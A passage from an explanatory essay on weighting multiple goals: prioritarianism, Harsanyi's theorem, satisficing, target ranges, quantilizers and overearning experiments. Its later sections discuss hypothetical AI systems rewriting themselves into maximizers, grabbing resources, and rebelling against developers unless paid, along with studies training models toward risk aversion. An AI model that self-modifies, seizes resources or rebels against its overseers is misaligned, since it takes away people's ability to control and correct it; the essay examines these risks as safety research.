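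Another axiom, anonymity, implies that swapping two people's levels of wellbeing makes no moral difference. We wouldn't expect the same of swapping levels of health and savings, though weights could account for the difference. So the theorem that derives a concave sum from these axioms doesn't carry over to goals without further argument.

### One life, several goals

Philosophers often object that utilitarianism ignores the *separateness of persons*. They say it is wrong to trade one person's loss against another's gain as if both fell within a single life, because the gain does not compensate the person who loses. Within a single life, however, such trades seem fine. Someone who gives up their evenings to train as a nurse also gets the career. Neglecting a hobby, unlike neglecting a child, gives no one grounds for complaint.

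*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve 2009) uses this thought to argue against prioritarianism. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) describes Otsuka and Voorhoeve's main case. A woman has an even chance of developing either a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time, or a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. She must take one of two treatments before she knows which it will be. One would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, and the other would cure the slight one. She is indifferent between the treatments, so on a standard measure their expected benefits are equal.

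Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her could reasonably be indifferent too. They then imagine a group of people, half of whom will develop one impairment and half the other, and think the stranger should choose the treatment for the very severe one. A prioritarian has to favour that treatment in both cases, because it gives an equal benefit at a lower level of well-being. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the prioritarian has missed the difference between choosing for one person and choosing for many.

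Otsuka and Voorhoeve's case concerns one person's possible futures, only one of which will happen. If the woman is unlucky, her only compensation is the chance she had of something better, whereas someone who trades leisure for a career receives the career. So if they are right about the woman, the argument against giving priority to one person's worst-served goal is even stronger.

Porter doubts that Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right. Porter doesn't find it counterintuitive to protect the woman from the chance of a life spent mostly in bed, even if she herself is indifferent. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite survey evidence for their judgement about the group, but Porter points out that they offer none for their judgement about the woman alone.

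Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies more directly. Tom is equally likely to be at level 10 or level 80. We can either raise him to 20 if he is at 10 or raise him to 91 if he is at 80, but we must choose before knowing his level. The second option is slightly better for him in expectation, averaging 50.5 rather than 50, but a prioritarian chooses the first.

Now suppose there is also Ted, who is badly off if Tom is well off and well off if Tom is badly off, and our choice affects both in the same way. Otsuka agrees that we should then help whoever is badly off. But nothing has changed from Tom's point of view, and Ted's prospects are the same as Tom's, so Parfit finds it hard to see how adding Ted could reverse the right answer.

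Otsuka and Voorhoeve also argue that a loss should weigh more when the matching gain would go to someone else. Suppose Jack will live to 70 unless we choose a treatment that gives him even chances of living to 60 or 90, and that this gamble is only just worth taking. They think it stops being worth taking if Jack bears the risk of the loss and Jill gets the chance of the gain. Parfit agrees but explains the difference by how badly off someone can expect to be, not by whether one or two people are involved. The gamble raises Jack's life expectancy to 75 in the first case and lowers it to 65 in the second, while Jill's rises to 80. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, argue that a concern only with how unequal the outcomes are cannot explain why the gamble stops being worth taking.

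Parfit's defence is weaker, though, when people choose for themselves. If a patient is unconscious and the doctors don't know what he would want, Parfit thinks that they should be cautious and that it would be wrong for them to take some risks that the patient could rationally take himself. If the patient is awake and prefers the larger expected benefit, the doctors can respect that. Parfit doesn't think the patient is rationally required to choose either way.

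Applied to goals, this reasoning would permit a person to protect their worst-served goal but not require them to. It would give more guidance to someone like Bob, the assistant who planned the private jet. If Bob can't reach Alice, he has a reason to protect her safety that Alice herself might choose to set aside.

The 1991 lecture also comes closer to a theory of priority among goals. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, to people who are worse off at the time, or to the most urgent needs. Suppose we can either slightly relieve a painful illness that sometimes affects the rich or pay for seaside holidays for the poor, and everyone involved would prefer a holiday to that much relief. Someone who would still relieve the pain gives priority to urgent needs, even when the people who have them are better off overall. Parfit says this view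 is not absurd, but sets it aside because it is not in any way egalitarian. The view gives some support to a concave rule for goals such as freedom from pain, but little for goals such as a faster running time, which nobody urgently needs.

### Goals that stand for people or moral views

Some goals do stand for people. Nagel's parent could list "the first child's wellbeing" and "the second child's wellbeing" as two goals, and a city council could have a goal for each district. The arguments for priority then apply directly, because a low goal level means someone is badly off.

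A goal can also stand for a moral view that the agent is unsure about. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers this kind of uncertainty in AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. Such a system might have to weigh a population's total wellbeing against its average. Eckersley discusses a "parliament" in which moral theories are given votes against each other, and a function called softmin, which gives most weight to the lowest input but still responds to the others. Eckersley objects that all of these methods need some exchange rate between the views, and that the impossibility theorems of population ethics still apply to them. These theorems show that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions.

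A population of 10,000 people at level 100 has a total of 1,000,000 and an average of 100. If the score is the total plus the average, 1,000,100 people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, score higher. Taking the square root of each before adding raises the number of people needed only to 1,018,082, and taking logarithms raises it to just over 100 million. A large enough population still scores higher because the total's square root or logarithm can grow without limit, while the loss on the average is limited. Eckersley would rather let the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, though it then needs another way to choose between them, such as asking a human.

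Ignoring a moral view also doesn't make the view worse off. The reason to give weight to a neglected view is that it might be true, in which case ignoring it could be a serious mistake. This reason for caution depends on how likely the view is to be true and how much is at stake, which a low goal level doesn't measure.

### The relabelling objection

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is really different from utilitarianism. For any measure of wellbeing $w$ and any concave function $g$, we can define a new measure $w^* = g(w)$. The prioritarian sum of $g(w)$ then equals the utilitarian sum of $w^*$. If $g$ is the square root, someone at level 9 on the old scale is at level 3 on the new one, and the prioritarian who seems to give priority to the worse off is only adding up wellbeing on a different scale.

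The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of wellbeing has to be plausible independently of the moral ranking. On the new scale, going from 0 to 1 on the old scale is as large a benefit as going from 1 to 4. A prioritarian would say that the second benefit is three times as large, and that the two matter equally only because the first goes to someone worse off. This reply relies on a distinction between how good something is for a person and how much it adds to the goodness of the outcome.

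There is no obvious distinction of that kind for goals. A pound is good for the person, if it is good at all, and not for the goal of having money. So someone who applies a concave function to their goals has two options.

If the goal levels already measure how much each goal adds to the person's life, the concave function distorts them. Suppose (20, 0) means that money adds 20 units of value and wellbeing adds none. That life is worth 20, and (10, 5) is worth 15. The logarithmic rule ranks the second life higher, although the person values it less.

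If instead the levels are amounts of something, such as pounds or hours, they don't measure value, and the concave function can convert them into better measures of it. The person then maximizes a linear sum of those measures. "Do not over-optimize" still has a coherent meaning here, which is that one shouldn't treat raw amounts as if they were value. But this is advice about measuring, and once the measure is right, it gives no further reason to optimize less.

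One way to resist the dilemma is to say precisely which quantity the function transforms. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this the "content problem" and notes that prioritarians have increasingly answered it with *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*. This scale is based on choices between gambles and places a coin toss between two outcomes exactly halfway between them. Greaves argues that giving priority on this scale and giving priority on a primitive scale of wellbeing are entirely distinct theories. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, goes further and defines priority through risk, without any measure of value. McCarthy defends the key idea but concludes that the view fails.

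### Harsanyi's theorem

Risk also gives utilitarians their most powerful argument. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few mild-looking conditions on gambles force the overall ranking to be a weighted sum. For goals, the conditions are:

- *Expected utility.* Each outcome has an overall score, and the agent ranks gambles by their average score.
- *Bernoulli.* For each goal taken alone, a gamble is exactly as good as its expected level.
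- *Ex ante Pareto.* If two gambles are equally good for every goal, they are equally good overall. If one is better for some goal and worse for none, it is better overall.

The proof is short if the levels can take any value in a range. Consider a coin toss between two outcomes, (a, b) and (c, d). By the Bernoulli condition, the toss is exactly as good for each goal as the sure midpoint, so by ex ante Pareto it is equally good overall. Expected utility implies that its score is the average of the scores of the two outcomes. Writing V for the overall score,

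$$V\!\left(\tfrac{a+c}{2}, \tfrac{b+d}{2}\right) = \tfrac12 V(a,b) + \tfrac12 V(c,d)$$

The score at every midpoint is therefore the average of the scores at the two ends. If V has no sudden jumps, it must be a weighted sum of the goal levels plus a constant. A strictly concave function gives the midpoint a higher score than that average, so anyone who uses a strictly concave rule must reject at least one of the three conditions.

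Giving up the Bernoulli condition, which may look like the easiest to drop, does not avoid the relabelling objection. Suppose a person who cares only about money is indifferent between a coin toss for 9 or 0 and a sure 2.25, just as someone who values money by its square root would be. If every goal works like this, averaging the square-root scores satisfies the other two conditions. But the square roots are then von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the rule adds them up linearly.

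Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes Amartya Sen and John Weymark's standard objection to Harsanyi, which accepts the sum but denies that utilities based on gambles measure wellbeing. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" never referred to a precise, separate quantity that these utilities could fail to measure. Money and years of life do have their own units, so for goals like these the level does differ from the utility. But pounds don't measure value, which leads back to the second half of the dilemma.

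### Two coin tosses

Suppose, then, that we should judge each goal by its expected level. An agent with two goals adds the square roots of their levels. It can have (4, 4) for certain, which scores 2 + 2 = 4. It could instead toss a coin between (9, 9) and (0, 0), or between (9, 0) and (0, 9). Either toss gives each goal an expected level of 4.5.

If the agent applies the function *ex post*, to each possible outcome before averaging, the first toss scores half of 6, or 3. The agent therefore rejects a gamble that is better in expectation for both goals, which violates ex ante Pareto. If the agent applies the function *ex ante*, to the expected levels, the toss scores 2 × √4.5, or about 4.24, and the agent accepts it.

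The ex ante rule gives the second toss 4.24 as well, because the expected levels are the same. But its two possible outcomes, (9, 0) and (0, 9), each score only 3, so the agent gives up an outcome that scores 4 for a gamble that is certain to score 3. This violates *state dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better however the coin lands. Anyone who ranks a sure (4, 4) above both (9, 0) and (0, 9) must break one of the two principles, because ex ante Pareto ranks the second toss above (4, 4) and state dominance ranks it below.

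| Option | Expected levels | Ex post score | Ex ante score | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (4, 4) | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss for (9, 9) or (0, 0) | 4.5, 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 4.5 |
| Toss for (9, 0) or (0, 9) | 4.5, 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 2.25 |

The last column uses a third rule, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010. It converts each outcome to its equally distributed equivalent before averaging. The equivalent is 9 for (9, 9) and 2.25 for (9, 0), since two goals at 2.25 also score 3. This rule accepts the first toss and rejects the second.

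**Ex post.** Parfit credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with first noticing that priority conflicts with ex ante Pareto. Rabinowicz saw "a striking divergence between prudence and prioritarian morality" but didn't count it against the view, and Parfit agrees. An act that is worse for everyone in expectation may still turn out better for those who end up badly off. The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues for priority by comparing people's claims to one outcome over another. Someone worse off has a stronger claim to the same benefit. Adler's framework also supports separability, which lets a decision-maker ignore everyone the choice is sure not to affect. The ex post rule keeps this property under risk.

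Giving priority to the worst off means passing up some gambles that are better in expectation for everyone. With persons this is a serious objection, since each of them could ask why we chose the option that was worse for them. That objection doesn't apply to goals, and an agent who refuses to risk (0, 0) may simply dislike risk. But repeated refusals can be wasteful. Someone who turns down the first toss every day for a year has about a 98 percent chance of ending up with a lower total on both goals than if they had always accepted. It therefore matters a great deal whether "outcome" means the result of a day or of a year.

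**Ex ante.** The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that if only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it seems better than giving it to the first person, because the toss is fairer, even though the possible outcomes are equally good. With square roots, the ex ante rule gives the toss 4.24 and a sure (9, 0) only 3, while the ex post rule gives both 3. Parfit has the same intuition. If we can cure either Jack or Jill, so that one lives to 80 and the other dies at 40, Parfit thinks we should give each an equal chance, which makes both life expectancies 60. Parfit's version of priority therefore counts both how well off people end up and how well off they can expect to be, but it leaves open how to weigh the two.

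The ex ante rule is inconsistent over time. An agent with a sure (4, 4) prefers a coin toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9). After the toss, the agent has an outcome that scores 3 and would swap it for (3, 3), which scores 3.46. Whichever way the coin lands, the two trades leave the agent with less of both goals than it had at the start. An agent that foresees this can refuse the toss or bind itself in advance to keep the result.

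The rule can also violate ex ante Pareto, even though satisfying that principle is supposed to be the rule's main advantage. If the agent chooses between (4, 4) and the uneven outcome after the coin lands, it takes (4, 4) every time, although always taking the uneven outcome would give both goals a higher expected level.

Diamond's reason doesn't apply to one person's goals, because nobody owes savings and leisure an equal chance. It does apply if the goals are the welfare of two children or two districts.

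**Expected equivalent.** Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend departures from ex ante Pareto in *Decide as You Would with Full Information*. In the second toss, we don't know who will lose, but we know that someone will. We also know that if we could see how the coin would land, we would choose (4, 4) either way. In the first toss, everyone gets the same outcome, so no inequality can arise, and Fleurbaey's rule evaluates it by the expected level.

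This rule violates separability, and with it ex ante Pareto in cases where people's fates differ. Suppose one goal could have a sure 4 or a coin toss between 9 and 0, while the other goal stays fixed. If the fixed goal is at 0, the toss has an expected equivalent of 1.13 and the sure option has 1, so the agent takes the toss. If the fixed goal is at 4, the toss has 3.63 and the sure option has 4, so the agent declines the toss. It would be odd for the wellbeing of a stranger on another continent to affect a choice like this, but it is less odd if the goals belong to one person, who might reasonably take different risks with their savings depending on their health.

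## Stopping at good enough: satisficing, target ranges and quantilizers

Someone who follows a concave rule still looks for the best option, however quickly the returns to a goal diminish. Under other proposals, the agent stops earlier. The best known comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people usually decide what would satisfy them, look at their options one at a time, and take the first that is good enough, rather than comparing them all. Simon later called this *satisficing*.

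Simon's main reason was that searching and calculating use up resources. Suppose someone is selling a house, each offer is equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000, and waiting for another offer costs £2,000. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least £280,000. One offer in five is that high, so on average the seller waits for five offers, spends £10,000 and sells for £290,000. Holding out for £299,000 would take about a hundred offers and cost £200,000. A seller who accepts £281,000 is therefore maximizing what they have left, on average, after paying for the search, even though a higher offer might have come later.

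Few sellers know the odds well enough to work this out. Simon thought people raise their standards as they go if satisfactory options are easy to find, and lower them if such options are hard to find.

Simon also let each of several goals have its own satisfactory level, so nobody has to add the goals together. This can lead to waste. In the ten-hour example, someone who would settle for 8 units of money and 4 of wellbeing can stop at (8, 4), even though (10, 5) would give them more of both. That may be sensible if finding a better split takes a lot of thought, but not if they already know of one.

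### Giving up something for nothing

The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1984 that it can be reasonable to stop at good enough even when doing better would require no sacrifice. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded in their car at night and offers them a free cabin. She goes down the list of cabins until she finds one that is large enough and in good repair, and doesn't look for the best. Most people would say she has done enough. But reading the rest of the list would have taken her some time, so Simon's account could explain the example too.

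Satisficing appealed to some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because a duty always to produce the best result seems too demanding. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that the several versions of the view it formulates all permit people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose a flood threatens twelve houses, an automatic pump will save them all, and saving ten counts as good enough. A satisficing rule then permits a bystander to switch the pump off and let two houses flood.

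Some defenders reply that people may do less than the best only if the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this reply also fails. A later version limits how much effort morality can demand, and requires people to do as much good as they can with whatever effort they make. It forbids switching off the pump, because the bystander could do more good with less effort by leaving it alone. Critics have attacked this version as well, but it is close to a rule for two goals, doing good and saving effort, that forbids giving up some of one without gaining some of the other.

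A strictly increasing concave rule also leaves the pump running, since the square root of 12 is larger than the square root of 10. Under such a rule, the agent gives up some of one goal only to get more of another, and nobody gains anything from two flooded houses.

### When a logarithm stops

A strictly increasing rule also gives the agent no reason to stop while it can raise one goal without lowering another. The natural logarithm rises by 0.69 when a goal level goes from 1 to 2, and by only 0.000001 when it goes from a million to a million and one, but the agent still prefers that tiny gain to none. It therefore takes all the resources it can get without setting back another goal. Having more goals doesn't change this. An agent that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its paperclip and staple counts would turn half the world's metal into paperclips and the other half into staples.

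A bounded function such as 1 − e^(−x) has the same problem. It keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so more x is always slightly better.

The agent does stop if its score includes a penalty of c points per unit, so that it maximizes ln x − cx. The gain from another unit is about 1/x, which falls as x grows, while the penalty stays at c. The two are equal at x = 1/c, and beyond that point each further unit lowers the score. The agent stops at 100 units if c is 0.01, and at 1,000 if c is 0.001.

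Where an agent stops depends on both how quickly its returns diminish and how many points, c, it loses for each unit it takes. An agent that gains one point from every unit, however many it has, takes everything if c is 0.99 and nothing if c is 1.01. For functions with inequality aversion ε, the agent stops at c^(−1/ε) units. If c is 0.01, that means 10,000 units with square roots (ε = 0.5), 100 with logarithms (ε = 1) and 10 at ε = 2.

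On this account, "do not over-optimize" means stopping when the next unit would do more harm than good. This is a coherent way to prevent excess, but only if the score includes the right amount of harm. Suppose each unit does 0.05 points of harm but the agent's score includes only 0.01. The agent should stop at 20 units, where the true score is about 2.0, but it continues to 100, where the true score is −0.4, which is lower than if it had stopped after one unit.

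### Target ranges

For some goals, too much is bad for the goal itself, as with the overwatered pot plant. Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems goals modelled on *homeostasis*, the process by which living things keep their temperature, food and water within healthy ranges. Each goal $i$ has a target $t_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the agent loses points for missing the target in either direction:

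$$\text{score} = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - t_i)^2$$

Because the misses are squared, one large miss lowers the score more than several small ones with the same total. Pihlakas points out that eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. If the targets are 2 units of food and 2 of water, with equal weights, then (2, 2) scores 0, (3, 1) scores −2 and (4, 0) scores −8. A plain sum would score all three the same.

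Pihlakas distinguishes *moderation*, which means recognising when there is too much of something and actively avoiding it, from *balancing*, which means preferring average results on all goals to extreme results on a few. Using logarithms gives only balancing, while penalising squared distances from a target gives both.

Pihlakas doesn't recommend targets for everything. Money and other all-purpose resources have no natural upper limit, so they get a function with diminishing returns instead. This matters because a target for money would bring back Bradley's objection. An agent with a target of 10 and a balance of 15 could raise its score by burning 5. (A ceiling such as the one on income in the Human Development Index makes the agent indifferent to the extra 5, but doesn't reward burning it.)

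The choice of units matters again when the two kinds of goal are combined. Suppose an agent looks after someone's body temperature, scored with a squared penalty, and their savings, scored with a natural logarithm. A fever three degrees Celsius above the target brings a penalty of 9 points, so savings would have to grow about 8,100-fold to make up for it. In Fahrenheit, the same fever is 5.4 degrees above the target and the penalty is about 29 points, so savings would have to grow 4.6-trillion-fold. Moving the zero of the temperature scale has no effect, as long as the target moves with it.

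An agent with only target-range goals can finish its work. In Pihlakas's example, an AI whose job is to make 100 paperclips makes them and then stays idle if its other goals are also within range. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to be easier to correct, because once it has met its targets it has little reason to stop people from giving it new ones.

Pihlakas also concedes several problems, including that people can set the targets badly. Suppose an agent divides 10 litres of water between two plants that need 5 litres each, and someone enters 15 as the second plant's target. The agent then gives all 10 litres to the second plant, because that scores −50 and an even split would score −100. The first plant dies of thirst, although its target was correct. For goals that are impossible to reach, Pihlakas thinks some kind of triage is necessary, since otherwise the agent would spend all its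 attention on the worst-served goal forever.

Other people could also manipulate the agent by pushing something out of its target range, for instance by creating a danger that the agent then has to deal with. An agent with many goals might become paralysed, particularly if it has to choose between options that it can't carry out halfway. And an agent that tried to keep food and water balanced at every moment would spend its day running between the two and end up with less of both.

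### Wanting to be certain

An agent with a target may still keep working to make sure that it has hit it. If the agent is uncertain about the true amount, its expected score with a weight of 1 is

$$-(\text{expected amount} - t)^2 - \text{variance}$$

where the variance measures how uncertain it is. Suppose an agent has made about 100 paperclips, but its count has a typical error of 2. The uncertainty costs it 4 points. If it counts n times, averages the independent results and corrects the number of paperclips, the loss falls to 4/n. Four counts reduce it to 1 and 400 counts reduce it to 0.01, but another count always helps a little. If each count costs 0.01 points, the agent stops after 20.

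Pihlakas argues that an AI with a very strong safety goal might similarly spend the whole universe's resources on verifying that it is safe, and so wants safety checks to have diminishing returns too. But the returns already diminish in the counting example, and the agent still never stops unless its score includes a penalty for counting.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, discusses a satisficer that avoids endless checking because it only needs its expected score to reach a set level. If that level is nine paperclips, the agent can stop when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten.

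Armstrong thinks this agent may be as dangerous as a maximizer. A maximizer pursuing a goal gets an expected score at least as high as a satisficer would, because it always makes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So a satisficer that can rewrite its own program can easily reach its level by turning itself into a maximizer. This may be its simplest option if the alternative is a complicated plan.

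Some readers objected that an agent that has already reached its level has no reason to rewrite itself, though one of them also described a case in which it does. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns them down. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. She can be satisfied only by becoming a maximizer, because she would then hold out for 10 and expect 9.

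If Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the 9, as a maximizer would, and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. So the case supports Armstrong's conclusion that satisficers can behave like maximizers, even if it doesn't show that they will change their programs.

Another reader suggested applying the limit to each outcome (the *ex post* rule) instead of to the expected score (the *ex ante* rule). A gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips produces 10 on average, so it satisfies an agent that only needs an expected 9. If the agent counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome, the gamble is worth almost nothing. Sally would also have no reason to hold out, because 9 and 10 would count the same. But an agent that limits each outcome this way is maximizing a bounded score, and it keeps checking because raising its confidence from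 99 to 99.9 percent still raises the expected score.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise form of satisficing in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A *quantilizer* chooses at random from among the better actions, which makes it a compromise between imitating people and maximizing. It works as follows:

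1. Start with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible action. It might describe how likely a person would be to take that action.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, such as 10 percent.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

The remaining actions had a total probability of q, so picking among them makes each one 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never picked. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms that nobody thought to put in the score.

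Suppose Bob, the assistant who wants to get Alice to her meeting as fast as possible, has 1,000 equally likely plans. The fastest is to clear the street for a private jet, which would do £1 million of damage. For simplicity, the other plans do no damage.

| How Bob chooses | Number of plans he picks from | Chance of the jet | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1,000 | 0.1% | £1,000 |
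| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | £10,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | £100,000 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% | £1 million |

The fastest plan would still rank first if we took the logarithm of Bob's speed. The quantilizer reduces the damage even though the score doesn't measure damage.

But a quantilizer usually does worse by its own score than a maximizer would. It may pick the fiftieth-fastest plan even when a faster one has no extra drawbacks. If the score were known to be right, this would be open to the same objection as switching off the pump, but people who use a quantilizer don't fully trust their score.

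Designers do have to trust the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* justifies this trust by arguing that designers may forget to penalize some failures, but should not forget to penalize mistakes they often make themselves. If people often did something disastrous that also scored well, a quantilizer would do it more often than they do.

MIRI argues that quantilizers can escape Armstrong's problem, because building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives building a maximizer a probability of one in a million, a 10 percent quantilizer will build one with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

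The bound is weaker over many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three separate steps, each with a 1 percent chance under the base distribution, so that all three happen together one time in a million. If every step scores well, a 10 percent quantilizer takes each one a tenth of the time, and the disaster happens one time in a thousand. That is 1,000 times as often, although each decision stays within its factor of 10. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and proves that finding the right policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

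Hard tasks are also a problem for quantilizers. If only one human attempt in a million would succeed at a task, a quantilizer based on human behaviour needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably. Its expected harm can then be up to a million times that of the people it imitates.

### Paying AI systems not to gamble

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AI systems so that money, computing power and other resources have diminishing returns for them. The aim is to make the systems cautious without requiring them to stop at good enough. They worry that an AI might end up with goals its developers didn't intend and rebel. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small wage for cooperating to a large but uncertain gain from rebelling, so people could pay it to cooperate.

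They recommend a bounded function like the one above, $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth and the exponential is the same as in Kolm's index of inequality. In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning almost unlimited resources, and the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay it what they offer. An offer of $394 is enough to stop it from rebelling, because 0.51 × u(394) is just over 0.5, the expected utility of rebelling. An AI that valued resources linearly would have to be offered about 98 percent of everything the rebellion could win.

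Logarithms would not work nearly as well. Suppose the AI has $1,000 and a successful rebellion would give it 10^30 dollars. With the same probabilities and a logarithmic function, people would have to offer it about 30 percent of that amount. At ε = 2, where the score has an upper limit, they would have to offer 50 times what the AI already has, or $50,000 here. With Thornley and MacAskill's function, the offer stays at $394 however rich the AI becomes.

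Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that the AI still wants more resources and would take them if it could do so safely. If it is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid, no offer is enough to dissuade it. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous, because the AI might prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a less certain wage of $394.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training can produce this kind of caution. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then tested it at astronomically high stakes. Before this training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option 2 percent of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70 percent, and other methods raised it to between 39 and 70 percent. They conclude that this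 is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the desired character instead. They wrote short first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if these were always in the prompt. Training used open-ended situations, while in the main tests the models chose between gambles with stated odds.

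The two Gemma models learned the character about as well as if they had the statements available, but the two Qwen models did much less well. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen versions made the recommended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the original format. For Gemma, training on the original format worked as well or better.

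As side effects, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of bets close to the point of indifference. The tests used imaginary money and gave the models no real chance to rebel. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether training could make a superintelligent AI reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were good enough to justify trying.

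## Experiments on people who trade wellbeing for money or rewards

A concave rule can only help people who act on their score. People can keep working for more chocolates even when they know that the fifth will please them less than the first and that they will never eat the tenth. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) call this overearning, which they define as giving up leisure to work and earn beyond one's needs.

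Overearning is hard to identify in ordinary life, because someone who works late may be saving for retirement, providing for their children or enjoying the job. Hsee and colleagues therefore designed a laboratory task that removes these reasons.

### Chocolates and noise

Each participant sat at a computer wearing headphones. For the first five minutes they could listen to piano music, or press a key to interrupt it with a short, unpleasant noise, like wood being sawed. They earned a chocolate each time they reached a set number of noises, and the screen showed how many chocolates they had. For the next five minutes they could eat their chocolates but not earn more, and they had to leave behind any they didn't eat. They knew all this in advance. According to the extract from the paper in MindBlog's *Overearning* (2013), the researchers also told them that their only objective was to make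 themselves as happy as possible.

One group earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and the other for every 120. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned 2.5. The researchers also described the procedure to a separate group to find out how many chocolates would have been enough, and that group chose four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

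The high earners' averages imply that they listened to about 215 noises, and that about 130 of those earned chocolates they did not eat. If the two goals are music and chocolates eaten, this is underperformance, because they could have heard more music and eaten just as many chocolates. If the second goal is chocolates earned, those 130 noises were not wasted, because they increased the number earned.

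Hsee and colleagues say that people worked about the same amount at either rate, though this is loose, since 2.5 chocolates at the low rate take 300 noises. But someone who had decided on four chocolates would have needed 80 noises at the high rate and 480 at the low one, and neither group's average is near those figures. The low earners could still have been acting sensibly, because each chocolate took six times as many noises and they might reasonably have settled for fewer, but the high earners' behaviour needs explaining.

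A second experiment made earning too much harmful. The researchers couldn't force people to eat chocolates, so they paid them in jokes, which appeared on the screen one after another until the participant had seen them all. The jokes had to fit into three minutes, so people who earned more had less time to read each one. The best number of jokes was 6.6 on average. The researchers asked half the participants how many jokes they wanted before they started work. These people earned 6.9 jokes, had about 26 seconds for each, and rated themselves significantly happier at the end than the others, who earned 11.3 and had about 16 seconds for each.

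The third experiment tested a cap on earnings. Participants needed to listen to only 10 noises to earn each chocolate, and they knew that after a certain number of chocolates they would get a message about whether they could earn more. At 12 chocolates, some learned that they had reached the limit and others that they could carry on. Both groups could keep listening to the noise. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* gives averages of about 9 chocolates earned with the cap and 15 without it, and 7 eaten in both groups. The capped group heard fewer noises and more music, and rated themselves happier.

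| Reward | Group | Average earned | How many were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 20 noises each | 10.7 | 4 |
| Chocolates | 120 noises each | 2.5 | 4 |
| Jokes | No question beforehand | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| Jokes | Asked how many they wanted | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Chocolates | No cap | 15 | 7 (number eaten) |
| Chocolates | Cap of 12 | 9 | 7 (number eaten) |

The cap of 12 could have lowered the average to 9 without making anyone plan better. The two groups had the same instructions until the twelfth chocolate, so the difference must come from people who got that far. For instance, if half the participants would have earned 6 chocolates and the other half 24, the average would be 15 without a cap and 9 with one.

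### Is the task too artificial?

Andy Lattal, a psychologist at West Virginia University, thinks the experiments show little more than that college students "earned more chocolates than they ate." In *Overearning?*, on the Aubrey Daniels website, Lattal objects that Hsee and colleagues drew a very broad conclusion from a narrow task, relied on people's ratings of their own happiness, and, most importantly, ignored reinforcement, the principle that people do more of whatever rewards them. Lattal argues that if participants kept pressing the key, something about the task must have been rewarding, and the researchers never found out what.

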